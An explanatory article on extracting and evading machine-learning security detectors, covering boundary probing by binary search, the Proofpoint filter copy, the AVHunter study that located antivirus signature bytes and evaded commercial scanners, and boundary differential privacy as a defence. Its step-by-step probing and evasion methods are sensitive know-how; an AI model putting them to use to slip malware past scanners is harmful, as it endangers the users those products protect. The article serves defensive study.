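# Privacy-preserving machine learning as a partial defence against the extraction of cybersecurity models

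## What extraction takes from a security model and what privacy tools were built to hide

Learned detectors do much of the classification in computer security. They look for malware in files, spam in messages, and intrusions in network flows (the traffic of one connection between two machines). A vendor trains a detector on inputs known to be good or bad, then gives customers, some of whom are attackers, access to its verdicts. An attacker who sends enough inputs and records the verdicts can train a copy of the detector, which researchers call model extraction or model stealing. The attacker can then test malicious files against the copy without the vendor seeing.

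Privacy-preserving machine learning is a group of techniques for training and using models without exposing the data involved. The main ones are differential privacy, secure computation, trusted hardware and federated learning. Some researchers now count them as protection for models too. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, lists differential privacy among the defences against extraction. Whether a technique helps depends on what it hides and from whom, and most of these techniques do not hide what extraction targets.

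### From a file to a verdict

Most designs start with feature extraction, in which a program turns the input into a fixed list of numbers. For a file, these might represent its size, how random its bytes look and which system functions it calls; for a message, its words, its links and the age of the sender's domain; for a network flow, its duration and the bytes sent each way. The model combines the numbers into a score, say between 0 and 1, and the software labels the input malicious if the score is above a threshold and benign if it is below.

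The vendor chooses the threshold, and the choice is awkward. A low one blocks customers' honest files and a high one lets malware through, while security products need both kinds of error to be very rare, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). (That document is the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, and it is the nearest thing the field has to a standard vocabulary.)

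The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the verdict changes. With two features, it is a line or curve with benign files on one side and malicious ones on the other, and with a thousand features it is the same kind of object, a surface in a thousand-dimensional space. An evader cares most about the part nearest their own malware, where the smallest change to the file turns a malicious verdict into a benign one. Anyone who knows where the boundary runs and which side is malicious can predict every verdict, so for someone who sees only verdicts, the boundary is equivalent to the whole detector.

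### Copies, and what attackers want them for

Model extraction means building a working copy of a model, or recovering its parameters (the numbers fixed in training), from its answers to chosen inputs. NIST's glossary limits the term to details of the architecture and parameters, while *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) also includes approximating the model's behaviour. The broader definition is more useful for security products, because a copy that gives the same verdicts helps an attacker evade detection just as well, even if its internals are entirely different.

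The copy is called a surrogate, though the literature has about a dozen names for it, including "knockoff" and "copycat". To make one, the attacker collects the target's outputs and trains the surrogate on them, using the target to label examples as a human expert would. Better attackers choose their queries as they go, picking inputs for which the surrogate's predictions are still uncertain.

Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate and the target give the same answer. It differs from accuracy. If each model is right about 95% of files, they agree on every file when they make the same mistakes, but on only 90% when they err on different files. The difference doesn't matter to a rival who wants a product to sell, but it matters to an evader, who is looking for the target's mistakes. Agreement also depends on the test inputs. If 99 out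 of 100 test files are benign, a surrogate that labels everything benign will agree with a good detector about 99% of the time and be worthless for evasion. A high agreement figure therefore means little unless one knows what the test set contained, and an ordinary test set may contain very few inputs near the decision boundary.

Services also differ in how much they return. Some give a score or an explanation along with the verdict, while label-only access gives just the class. Withholding the score slows an attacker down, because a drop from 0.90 to 0.85 would show that a change to the file helped, even if the verdict stayed "malicious". Even so, Oliynyk and colleagues report that adversaries have in some cases built almost identical copies from labels alone. Antivirus products are the natural place to test this because they often return little more than yes or no.

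How good the copy must be depends on why the attacker wants it. Some attackers want to avoid the expense of gathering samples, paying experts to label them and tuning the training, and a copy of similar accuracy is enough for that. Others want the exact parameters, which they can get from simple models by algebra. A logistic regression on d features has d + 1 unknown parameters, and each exact score gives one linear equation in them, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve the system. Neural networks are harder. Vassilev and colleagues, drawing on work by Matthew Jagielski and others, report that exact extraction is impossible in general and that even a functionally equivalent copy is NP-hard to obtain, which means that no one knows an efficient method for the worst case. This result offers limited protection against evasion, because it concerns a copy that matches the original on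 every input, while an evader only needs one that matches around their own malware.

Security vendors have most reason to fear that evader, who wants a private copy of the model to test files against. Vassilev and colleagues write that extraction is often a step toward other attacks. An attacker who holds a model with known weights can calculate which changes to a file lower its score most, instead of guessing, and can submit the file to the real detector only once it is ready. They mention researchers who got past Proofpoint's email protection in roughly this way, by training a shadow model and using what they learned from it against the real system.

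Preventing extraction would not end evasion. Different models for the same task tend to learn overlapping decision boundaries, so an attacker can craft files that evade models they built themselves, without querying the target, and hope that the files evade the target too. Many attackers use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study in which Giovanni Apruzzese and others examined a commercial phishing detector and found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that its image model had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made those examples by cropping, masking or blurring images, without running an optimisation.

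### Ten answers

Boundary probing means sending nearly identical inputs to find where the answer changes. In a simple one-dimensional example, a detector gives every input a score between 0 and 1 and flags those that score above a threshold t. The attacker doesn't know t and sees only whether an input is flagged, but can prepare an input with any score.

Say t is 0.637. The attacker starts in the middle, with an input that scores 0.5. The detector doesn't flag it, so t is at least 0.5. An input at 0.75 comes back flagged, so t lies between 0.5 and 0.75. An input at 0.625 does not, and one at 0.6875 does. Each answer halves the interval that can still contain t. After ten answers the interval runs from about 0.6367 to 0.6377, and its width is

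(1/2)^10 = 1/1024 ≈ 0.001

Ten more answers would bring the width below one millionth. No other sequence of ten inputs can guarantee a narrower interval than this search does, because ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 possible combinations and so can distinguish at most 1,024 intervals. The search needs few inputs because the attacker picks each one after seeing the last answer. An attacker who had to fix all the inputs in advance would need 1,023 evenly spaced ones to match the precision of ten chosen one at a time. If t is random, ten inputs with random scores would leave an interval that is, on average, a sixth of the whole range.

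The same method works on detectors with many features. The interval is now the straight line between the feature lists of a benign file and a malicious one. The verdict changes somewhere on that line, and repeated halving finds the point. If the boundary is flat, as it is for a linear model, d such points in general position determine it, up to rounding error, for a model with d features. With 100 features and ten queries per point, this takes 1,000 queries. A neural network's boundary curves, so the same number of queries recovers only a local patch, but that may be all the attacker needs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box evasion attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and one of the label-only methods they describe follows a random walk along the boundary.

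The example is generous to the attacker because it lets them choose any score. In practice, there may be no file whose features lie halfway between those of two others. A malicious program must still run and do its harm after every change. Vassilev and colleagues cite Fabio Pierazzi and others on how hard it is to get from a point in feature space back to a working program, though Pierazzi's group did manage it for Android malware. Ten answers is therefore the attacker's best case, and a real search will usually need more.

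### Four secrets

In those ten steps the attacker received only what the service was supposed to provide. They saw no training record or other customer's file, and never broke into the vendor's server.

A security model involves at least four separate secrets. The training records are the files, messages and network flows the vendor's model learned from, some of them confidential. The user's query is the input a customer submits for checking, which may be just as confidential. The stored parameters are the model's numbers on the vendor's disk or in memory. The function is the rule that assigns a verdict to every possible input. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks on the privacy of the data from attacks on the privacy of the model. The further distinction between parameters and function matters because a tool can hide one completely and leave the other exposed.

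It is easy to see that they come apart. Swap two hidden units in a layer of a neural network, along with all their connections, and the list of parameters changes while every answer stays the same. A vault around the parameters protects the list. But each answer that leaves the service is a value of the function, at a point that the client chose, and no lock on the server changes that. A service whose answers revealed nothing about the function would be useless to honest customers too. So anything that protects the function itself has to make the answers fewer or less exact, and both cost something in utility, the usefulness of the service to honest users. (Vassilev and colleagues do mention query limits and the detection of suspicious queries, and advise caution with them, because a motivated and well-funded attacker can get around both.)

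### What differential privacy bounds

Differential privacy protects the training records. It is a mathematical definition that many algorithms can satisfy, usually by adding random noise. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006, and it is now established enough that NIST has published guidance on how to judge claims about it, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025).

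Let M be a randomised algorithm, for instance a training procedure with noise in it. Call two datasets D₁ and D₂ neighbours if they differ in one protected item, usually one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbours D₁ and D₂ and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

With δ = 0 this is the original "pure" definition, which NIST's December 2023 draft of the guidelines writes as a ratio of the two probabilities. Any result an attacker hopes for is nearly as likely without the record as with it, and the privacy budget ε limits how far the two probabilities can differ. At ε = 0.1 they can differ by a factor of at most 1.11, and at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7. If δ = 0, an attacker who starts with even odds on whether a certain file was in the training set can never become more than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) sure that it was, which is 52.5% for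 ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1. Real deployments often use a larger ε. The 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61, according to Vassilev and colleagues, which corresponds to a factor of about 330 million. A bound that loose guarantees almost nothing, although the real leakage may be far smaller.

The parameter δ allows rare failures, which can expose a person's data completely. NIST's draft gives the example of an algorithm that picks one of n people and publishes all of that person's data. This algorithm satisfies the definition of differential privacy if δ exceeds 1/n, so a sensible δ is much smaller than 1/n.

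The choice of protected item, which NIST calls the unit of privacy, matters as much as ε. Suppose a company contributes 600 phishing emails to a spam filter's training set. If the unit is one email, the guarantee covers each email, but the effective ε for hiding whether the company contributed at all is 600 times larger. ε also adds up over repeated releases, so ten analyses of the same data at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 1.

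The inequality does not concern the detector's boundary. If a vendor trains a detector with differential privacy and then publishes it, including its parameters, the guarantee for the training records still holds in full, because no further processing of a differentially private result can weaken it. The definition already allows for an attacker who has the entire model, so it does not prevent an attacker from getting one. The threshold search works on such a detector exactly as it does on any other. Vassilev and colleagues state that differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model.

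NIST's draft explains that differential privacy permits conclusions about a population, meaning those that would come out much the same without any one person's data. A good detector's decision boundary is such a conclusion, because it should move little when one file is removed from the training set. But researchers can apply the same kind of inequality to a different protected item, as boundary differential privacy does by adding noise to answers near the boundary.

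### The other tools

Secure inference uses cryptography to compute a model's answer without showing the input to the server or the parameters to the client. The two sides work on encrypted or split-up values, and only the final answer is readable. That answer is normally the same one the unprotected detector would give, so a client can still run the threshold search.

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area of a computer, meant to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. A vendor might use one to run a detector on a customer's machine without revealing the parameters, though the detector would still return its verdicts.

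Federated learning trains one model across several organisations, which share model updates but keep their data to themselves. A group of hospitals could train an intrusion detector this way without pooling their traffic logs. Usually every participant receives the finished model, so a dishonest one does not need to extract it.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that secure computation can keep data and parameters confidential during training, but people who later query the model may still extract information about either. The last column of the table assesses whether each tool prevents such extraction by a client who can send queries and read the answers.

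| Tool | Secret it hides | From whom | Does it hide the function from a querying client? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy in training | Whether any one record was in the training data, within the limits of ε and δ | Anyone who sees the model or its answers | No |
| Secure inference | The user's query | The server | No |
| Secure inference | The stored parameters | The client | No |
| Trusted execution environment | Parameters and data inside the isolated area | The machine's owner and its other software | No |
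| Federated learning | Raw training records | The other participants and the coordinating server | No |
| Boundary differential privacy | Whether two answers near the boundary come from the same class | The querying client | In part, near the boundary only |

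## Copying antivirus products from yes-or-no answers

In 2019 the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers copied part of Proofpoint's commercial email filter. This was easy because the filter wrote its scores into each message's headers, the technical data that mail programs normally hide, so anyone who got a message back could read how the model had rated it. Their published code, *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019), trains a copycat model on sets of scored emails. People in the field call the case Proof Pudding, after the code, and it is listed in the public register of software flaws as *CVE-2019-20634* (MITRE). According to that entry, an attacker can use what they learn from the copy to write emails that receive favourable scores. The AI Vulnerability Database, AVID (2023), records that the researchers used the copy to get past the live system.

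Proofpoint disputed how much the researchers had copied. Its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the flaw as low in severity and describes the copied number as an interim score that doesn't block spam directly. The company also says that it updates its spam rules every five minutes and that most of its customers run a newer engine as well. Because that engine scores each recipient differently, Proofpoint argues, a dataset collected in bulk would be of little use against it. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and they are slightly at odds with AVID's account of the bypass.

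The response also shows how scores could leak. If a customer's filter passed on mail for addresses that didn't exist, the customer's mail server could bounce it back to the sender with the score header attached. Customers could prevent this by checking first that recipients exist, or by switching off the header, which Proofpoint says doesn't affect how well the product works. Proof Pudding establishes that outsiders could copy a deployed filter, but neither the CVE entry nor the repository's description gives the number of emails required or how closely the copy agreed with the original.

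Switching off the header removes the score but leaves the verdict. Two years later, in the talk *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pearce and Severi (2021) ranked model outputs by their value to an attacker. They ranked a full set of scores first and a single score second, but still rated a label alone as "good".

Rigaki and Garcia (2022), in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, took on antivirus products as well as malware classifiers, and they list reasons to expect trouble: the products are very complex, malware changes all the time, and vendors tolerate very few false alarms. Their surrogates were neural networks that learned from verdicts alone. A later group, Yang and colleagues, retrained the two best designs on the verdicts of eleven antivirus products, with about 200,000 labelled files for each product. On average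 the surrogates agreed with the products on 94.67% and 94.50% of test files. (The later group had a competing method to promote, but these are high figures for a baseline.)

### AVHunter

That competing method is AVHunter. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to copy antivirus products' verdicts and identify which bytes of a file each verdict depends on. They targeted the open-source scanner ClamAV and ten commercial products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky, ESET, Avast and McAfee. Each product reported only whether it classified a file as malicious. They ran everything on a Windows desktop with a single consumer graphics card.

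The researchers gathered 241,070 Windows programs, half of them malicious. AVHunter first searches each malicious file for what the paper calls boundary points, the bytes that, if changed, stop the antivirus product from recognising the pattern it searches for. It then trains one neural network per product, using the verdicts and the positions of the boundary points as labels. Given a new file, the network predicts the product's verdict and the probability that each byte is a boundary point.

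AVHunter's second output distinguishes it from the earlier surrogates. Once the network is trained, its owner can use it to locate the decisive bytes of a new file without sending that file to the antivirus product.

### Why one bit is enough

An attacker learns very little from the verdict on an ordinary file. If the file is well-known malware, for example, they could have guessed the answer. A query provides a full bit of information only when both answers are equally likely, and an attacker who chooses the inputs can submit files that meet this condition.

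An antivirus product might recognise a million-byte program by a signature, a stored run of, say, twelve bytes. To find those bytes, an attacker can blank out half the file and submit it again. The new verdict shows whether the blanked half held part of the signature. This is the same threshold search as in the one-dimensional example, with a position in the file in place of a score. Twenty answers are enough to single out one byte in a megabyte file, since 2^20 is 1,048,576.

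The measured number of queries is close to that. Yang and colleagues needed an average of 19.20 queries per decisive byte and 66.53 per malicious file, which implies three or four decisive bytes in an average file. Each file took an average of 1.91 seconds, or about 0.03 seconds per query. If those averages hold across all 120,573 malicious files, mapping one product takes about eight million queries and less than three days.

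The search takes this little work only because so few bytes decide the verdict. If a detector adds up weak evidence from thousands of places, no short run of bytes is decisive, and the search could take very long. Yang and colleagues make this point about products with machine-learning components, and they abandoned the search on any file with 20 or more decisive bytes. On average across the eleven products, 93.26% of the malicious files had fewer than 20.

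This is consistent with *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2016), which examined four commercial scanners and found overly simple signatures built on short byte patterns. Ten years later, antivirus products also use cloud lookups and behavioural monitoring, but for most of the files in the AVHunter study, a few bytes still determined the static verdict, which a scanner reaches without running the file.

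ClamAV is the only product in the study whose signatures are public, so it is the only one for which people outside the vendor can check whether AVHunter finds the bytes the product looks at. Yang and colleagues worked out which signatures each malicious file had triggered and where in the file they matched. They managed this for 96.64% of the files, and in 97.39% of those, the bytes found by probing overlapped with the true signature region. Overlap is a lenient standard, though, and ClamAV is an easy case for a method that looks for short patterns.

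### Agreement is not the boundary

On the test files, the AVHunter surrogates gave the same answers as their targets 97.43% of the time on average. They also reproduced the products' mistakes. F-Prot, the weakest product in the study, classified 66.22% of the files correctly. Its surrogate classified 65.73% correctly and matched F-Prot's answers on 97.88%.

Even these high figures don't establish that a surrogate has found the boundary. For example, a product might flag a family of malware by one signature, while the surrogate has learned only that programs in this family are small, look compressed and call certain system functions. Ordinary members of the family have the signature and all of these properties, so the two models agree on them. Changing one byte of the signature makes the product miss a file, but the surrogate still flags it because the other properties remain. Conversely,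 adding harmless material to the file may lead the surrogate to classify it as benign, while the product still detects the intact signature.

An ordinary test set contains almost no files of either kind, so it can't distinguish a surrogate that has learned the rule from one that has learned only what usually accompanies it. Telling them apart requires examining files near the boundary or using the surrogate to locate the boundary, and Yang and colleagues did some of both.

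Recall measures how well a surrogate locates the decisive bytes. It is the share of the known decisive bytes that fall inside the regions the surrogate predicts, and it averaged 85.07% on files that the surrogate had not seen in training. The predicted regions covered only 0.05% of the files' content, about 500 bytes in a megabyte, so luck can't explain the result. On average, 64.29% of the predicted regions contained a known decisive byte, though for Windows Defender only 36.39% did. The other predictions were wrong, or at least unconfirmed.

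They also altered 2,000 malicious files in ways that keep a program working, and counted how many each surrogate still flagged.

| Surrogate | What it learned from | Agreement on ordinary test files | Altered malware it still flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFNN-TL (Rigaki and Garcia's design) | Verdicts | 94.67% | 62.51% |
| dualFFNN (Rigaki and Garcia's design) | Verdicts | 94.50% | 59.46% |
| AVHunter | Verdicts and decisive bytes | 97.43% | 89.86% |

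The surrogates differ by only three points in agreement on ordinary files, but by about thirty points on altered ones. The last column is weaker evidence than it appears, because it leaves out the products' own verdicts on the altered files. A surrogate therefore scores higher when it flags an altered file that the real product misses, even though this makes it a worse copy.

In the most informative experiment, Yang and colleagues tested the real products. They changed malicious test files at the places where the surrogates predicted decisive bytes, and on average 83.78% of the changed files got past the product in question. Two older evasion methods, GAMMA and MalGuise, which used only the same surrogates' verdicts, got 9.43% and 20.87% of files past the products. So a surrogate with 97% agreement was not much help to an attacker who used only its verdicts. However, the three methods also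 change files in different ways, which may account for some of the gap. The 83.78% counts every changed file that the products no longer flagged, whether or not it still worked. The researchers checked only 48 changed samples for this, and 91.67% of them still worked.

In a reverse test, the researchers inserted predicted regions into harmless programs, and nine of the eleven products raised false alarms, on 81.33% of the programs on average. They found no region that had this effect on ESET or F-Prot, probably because those two require some further condition before they flag a file. The commercial products' signatures are secret, so these false alarms and the evasion result are the best evidence that the surrogates had found something those products really use.

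### Seven months later

Yang and colleagues' surrogates still closely matched the antivirus products after seven months, despite the vendors' constant updates. They were retested against later versions of seven products (the other four were offline tools or discontinued). Average agreement fell from 97.53% to 96.39% after three months and to 95.94% after seven. ESET's surrogate lost 0.21 percentage points, and Windows Defender's lost the most, falling from 97.29% to 95.00%.

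The follow-up used the same test files as before, so the small change shows that the products mostly kept their verdicts on old files. One would expect this, since vendors add rules for new threats and have little reason to delete rules that still work. The follow-up didn't test the surrogates on malware written during those seven months, so it provides little evidence about drift, the change over time in the files a detector scans.

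The files altered to evade the products lost effectiveness faster. Their average success rate fell by 7.26 points over the seven months. Against Windows Defender it fell by 16.08 points, although Defender's agreement figure dropped by only 2.29. The updates had evidently moved the decision boundary in places that matter for evasion, with little effect on agreement on ordinary files. Even so, most of the stolen knowledge remained useful for more than half a year, and a vendor hoping to stay ahead of copying through updates would have to retire or replace old patterns far more often than these seven did.

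### How far the result reaches

The study is a preprint, and its numbers come from a single group. It covers only static detection. An antivirus product may still catch a file that passes the static scan, either when the file runs or through analysis in the vendor's cloud. The 83.78% evasion rate therefore applies only to the static scanner, and the rate against all the protection a customer has installed may be lower.

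The choice of files probably helped the attack. Yang and colleagues left out programs larger than a megabyte, and they concede that concentrating on files with fewer than 20 decisive bytes may favour simple detection logic. Three quarters of the malware came from two existing research collections, BODMAS (2021) and SOREL-20M (2020). Vendors have had years to write simple signatures for malware of that age. For new malware, they may have to rely on heuristics and cloud checks, which are harder to copy with this kind of search. The training and test files also came from the same collections, so some test files may have been closely related to training files.

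Despite these caveats, static scanners still fail to keep their detection methods secret. However, the results apply mainly to old malware and short signatures, and it would be a mistake to expect the same 85% recall for a purely statistical detector.

### What a defence has to work with

Many defences against extraction round the model's score, add a little noise to it, or withhold it, as Proofpoint's customers could. An antivirus product that gives only yes-or-no answers has no score to protect in these ways. Noise could only flip its answers, and flipping a correct answer causes either a missed infection or a false alarm.

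The queries are also very easy to make. Eight million queries to an online service would be conspicuous, but the products in the AVHunter study ran on the researchers' own computer and imposed no limit. A scanner installed on a customer's machine may report few or none of its queries to the vendor, which can't limit queries it doesn't see. Storing the model on that machine also raises other problems.

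The simplest boundary defence assumes a smooth boundary and adds noise to answers only within a narrow band around it. This requires a way to measure distance, but malware features are often discrete. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) gives the example of a call to a system function, which a program either makes or doesn't make. One could count changed bytes instead, but fewer than 20 changed bytes separate 93.26% of the malware in the AVHunter study from a clean verdict. Most harmless files are much further from the boundary, since a file has to contain a whole signature before the product flags it. A band measured in bytes would therefore put the noise mainly on malware that the product now catches, and customers would have more missed infections.

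Yang and colleagues suggest some countermeasures but tested none of them. A product could look for signs of probing before it scans a file and give misleading answers when it finds them. It could update its signatures faster. It could also keep several independent patterns for each threat and pick among them at random at each scan, so that a search by halving receives inconsistent answers. With random choice, every answer about an unaltered file can still be correct, since any of the patterns would catch it. But the vendor would have to find several good patterns instead of one, each as free of false alarms as the original.

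## Adding noise near the decision boundary

The boundary differentially private layer is software that sits between a classifier and its clients and deliberately returns some wrong answers. Zheng, Ye and colleagues designed it to counter boundary probing in *BDPL* (2019). They reasoned that attackers learn most from nearly identical inputs on either side of the decision boundary, while most honest queries fall far from it, so noise near the boundary should hinder the attacker much more than the customer. A year later, their *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation* extended the layer to models with more than two classes and tested it against a stronger attack.

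### The zone and the guarantee

The model's owner picks a distance Δ. The boundary-sensitive zone contains every input closer to the decision boundary than that:

Z_Δ = {x : dist(x, f) < Δ}

Here f is the classifier and dist is a distance measure. The zone extends Δ on each side of the boundary. In most of the experiments, Δ is 1/8, with features ranging from −1 to 1.

Inside the zone, the layer has to satisfy ε-boundary differential privacy, or ε-BDP. Take any two inputs in the zone, with true classes y₁ and y₂, and let A(y₁) and A(y₂) be the answers the client receives. The requirement is

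e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[y₁ = y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] / Pr[y₁ ≠ y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] ≤ e^ε

An attacker probing the boundary wants to know whether two nearby inputs lie on the same side of it. At ε = 0.01 the ratio can't exceed 1.01, so an attacker who starts with even odds can be at most 50.25% sure either way.

This guarantee does not apply outside the zone, where the layer returns the model's unaltered verdicts, so an attacker can still find the zone and locate the boundary to within about Δ. The inequality also depends on the even odds. Zheng and colleagues assume that the attacker has no prior knowledge of the boundary, but a real attacker knows that two files differing in a single byte usually get the same verdict. They also claim protection however many queries the attacker sends, but the definition covers only two answers at a time.

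### Randomised response

The noise comes from randomised response, a survey method that Stanley Warner published in 1965 for sensitive questions. In a common version, each respondent tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and say "yes" or "no" according to the second toss. A "yes" then proves little about the person who gave it, but researchers can still estimate the true share of "yes" answers. If 40% of a large sample say "yes", about 25 points of that come from the second toss, and the remaining 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 30%.

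A label-only service can also add noise to its labels. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the basic method, in which the service returns the model's label with a fixed probability and otherwise returns a different label at random. They class the boundary layer, which randomises labels only in the zone near the decision boundary, as an adaptation of this method.

How biased should the coin be? Let p be the probability that the layer returns the true label, and suppose that two answers match. If the layer kept both labels or flipped both, the true classes are the same, and this has probability p² + (1 − p)². If it flipped exactly one, the classes differ, which has probability 2p(1 − p). ε-BDP lets the ratio of these two numbers be at most e^ε. Zheng and colleagues set it to exactly that,

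[p² + (1 − p)²] / [2p(1 − p)] = e^ε

and solve for p, keeping the solution above one half:

p = 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1)/(2 + 2e^ε)

For ε = 0.01, the square root is 0.142 and the denominator is 4.02, so the second term is 0.035 and the layer returns the true label 53.5% of the time.

| ε | True label | Flipped label | Greatest certainty about whether two classes match, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
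| 0.01 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| 0.16 | 64.1% | 35.9% | 54.0% |
| 0.64 | 77.8% | 22.2% | 65.5% |
| 1 | 84.0% | 16.0% | 73.1% |

*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) gives the flip rate at ε = 0.01 as 0.48, but the formula gives 0.465. The difference matters more than it looks because an answer in the zone reveals information about its own input only through the flip rate's distance from one half, which is 3.5 percentage points instead of 2.

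This ε is also not directly comparable with the ε of differentially private training. For a single answer, the ordinary definition compares p with 1 − p. At 53.5% and 46.5%, the ratio is 1.15, which corresponds to an ordinary ε of 0.14, fourteen times the stated value.

### From query to answer

When an input arrives, the layer goes through these steps:

1. It looks for a stored answer to exactly this input. If there is one, it returns that.
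2. Otherwise it runs the model and gets the true label.
3. It moves one feature up by Δ, then down by Δ, and runs the model on each changed input. It repeats this for the other features until a label changes or none are left. A model with d features has 2d such corner points.
4. If a corner gets a different label, the layer treats the input as inside the zone, tosses the biased coin, stores the result and returns it. If no corner does, it returns the true label.

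The stored answers stop an attacker from sending one input a thousand times and taking the majority answer. Without them, the layer fails against a later attack, according to the survey *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023).

The corner test doesn't need a formula for the boundary, which a neural network wouldn't provide. If moving one feature by Δ changes the label, the boundary must cross that path, so the input is less than Δ away. The converse, that the test catches every input within Δ of the boundary, is less reliable. It holds for Manhattan distance, which adds up the changes to all the features, provided the boundary is nearly flat at that scale. With straight-line distance, the test can miss many inputs within Δ of the boundary. If the boundary is flat and depends equally on d features, moving one of them by Δ brings the input closer by only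 Δ/√d, so with 113 features the test finds a band less than a tenth as thick as intended.

For a model with several classes, the layer finds the corners whose labels changed and uses the most common new label as the alternative. It then returns either that label or the true one, depending on the coin flip. To save time, the owner can test a sample of the features instead of all of them.

The layer works best against attacks like the threshold search from the first section, where ten answers located a threshold of 0.637 to within a thousandth. If the zone extends 1/8 on each side of the threshold, from 0.512 to 0.762, the attacker's first input, at 0.5, still gets a true answer, but the next nine would all fall inside the zone. At ε = 0.01, the chance that all nine answers are true is 0.535^9, or about 0.4%. The attacker almost always ends up with an equally narrow interval in the wrong place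 and can't detect the mistake from the answers.

But the attacker may not need the exact threshold. If they lower a file's score until it leaves the zone on the benign side, they get the model's verdict without noise, "benign", and so does everyone else who submits that file. The layer only forces the attacker to change the file somewhat more, to move its score up to Δ past the boundary.

### Twelve points at most

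Zheng and colleagues first tested the layer on three tabular datasets. One labels 8,124 mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Another contains census data on 48,842 adults, which the models used to predict whether income exceeded $50,000 in one task and race in another. The third is a social survey of 16,127 people, from which the models predicted happiness. For each of the four tasks, the group trained a logistic regression and a small neural network with 20 hidden units.

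The attacker used line search, which probes between two inputs with different labels. The surrogate had the same design as the target, and the attacker could send 20,000 queries. With Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.01, the layer lowered the surrogate's agreement with the target on inputs near the boundary by up to 12 percentage points. The drop was only 5 or 6 points for the neural networks that predicted race and happiness. The layer had little effect on any model below 5,000 queries.

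Utility, here the share of honest answers left unchanged, settled above 80% in seven of the eight cases and near 90% in four. The exception was logistic regression on census income. These figures allow a rough check on the premise that honest queries rarely fall near the boundary. If the layer flips 46.5% of the answers in the zone and 10% of all answers change, the zone must hold about 21% of honest inputs. At 80% utility it holds about 43%, which is still a minority but too large a share to call rare.

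The size of the zone, Δ, affected agreement more than the flip rate did. Widening Δ from 1/64 to 1/8 cut agreement by up to 12 points for logistic regression and 10 for neural networks. Lowering ε from 0.64 to 0.01 more than doubled the flip rate but cut agreement by at most 4 points.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the loss of utility is an acceptable trade-off. In one case, an attacker used 15,000 queries to raise agreement with an undefended model from 90% to 97%. The layer cancelled that gain but reduced utility by 11%, which they count as about 1,500 spoiled queries. This comparison treats an attacker's wasted query and a wrong answer to a customer as equally bad, which may be tolerable when a model guesses someone's income but not when a product decides whether a file may run.

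They also compared the layer with uniform flipping, which randomises answers at the same rate regardless of the input. Using logistic regression on the mushroom data, they adjusted the uniform rate until the surrogates extracted under the two defences agreed with the target equally often overall. Near the boundary, the layer's surrogate agreed with the target 5 to 7 percentage points less often than the other surrogate, so the layer does concentrate the damage there, as intended. The group concluded that the layer also preserves utility better, but they had matched the defences on agreement, and the published comparison doesn't give the number of honest answers uniform flipping changed.

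The extended paper adds image classifiers and ActiveThief, an extraction attack that uses ordinary images from an unrelated collection. Its strongest form picks varied images close to the decision boundary, and its simplest picks images at random. The targets were convolutional networks, a standard design for images, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

| Attack | Target | Drop in agreement | Utility |
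|---|---|---|---|
| Line search | Eight models on mushroom, census and survey data | Up to 12 points | Above 80%, with one exception |
| ActiveThief, probing | MNIST network | 4 points | Above 90% |
| ActiveThief, probing | CIFAR-10 network | 2.7 points | Above 90% |
| ActiveThief, random images | Both networks | 1.5 points each | Above 90% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the group measured agreement on ordinary test images for ActiveThief and near the boundary for line search. Still, the protection shrinks as the models grow and as the attacker relies less on probing. Even when agreement drops by a few points, the attacker can still copy much of the model. *D-ADD* (Mei, 2025) reports that label-only attacks have reached about 93% of the target's performance on CIFAR-10 and up to 98% on MNIST.

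### A zone without an edge

Choosing Δ is difficult. If it is too small, part of the boundary region is unprotected, and if it is too large, honest users get noise for no reason. Zheng and colleagues therefore designed a version without a sharp edge. It replaces the ε in the coin formula with

c = ε · dist(x, f)/Δ

On the boundary, c is zero and the probability of flipping the answer is one half. At distance Δ, the probability is the same as in the original layer, and beyond Δ it keeps falling but never reaches zero. The software estimates the distance to the boundary by repeating the corner test, doubling or halving the step each time.

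At ε = 0.16, this version had about the same utility as the original layer, over 80%, and protected better. Agreement was lower from the first few thousand queries, and for logistic regression it ended 4 points lower than with the original layer. Changing ε also had a much larger effect. Lowering it from 0.64 to 0.01 cut agreement by up to 25 points for logistic regression and 15 for the neural network, but utility fell by 35 points, so much of the extra protection came from giving everyone more wrong answers.

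The group acknowledges several limits. The layer changes labels, so it can't protect a service against attacks that work from probabilities. The corner test may behave unpredictably when inputs have thousands of dimensions. An image altered in one pixel value may not resemble anything the model has learned to classify, so its label may not change when it should. The group suggests measuring distance inside the network, after it has compressed the input, or using the network's gradients. Either would require access to the model's internals, which the original layer was designed not to need. The group also warns that the version for several classes may concentrate its noise on particular pairs of classes.

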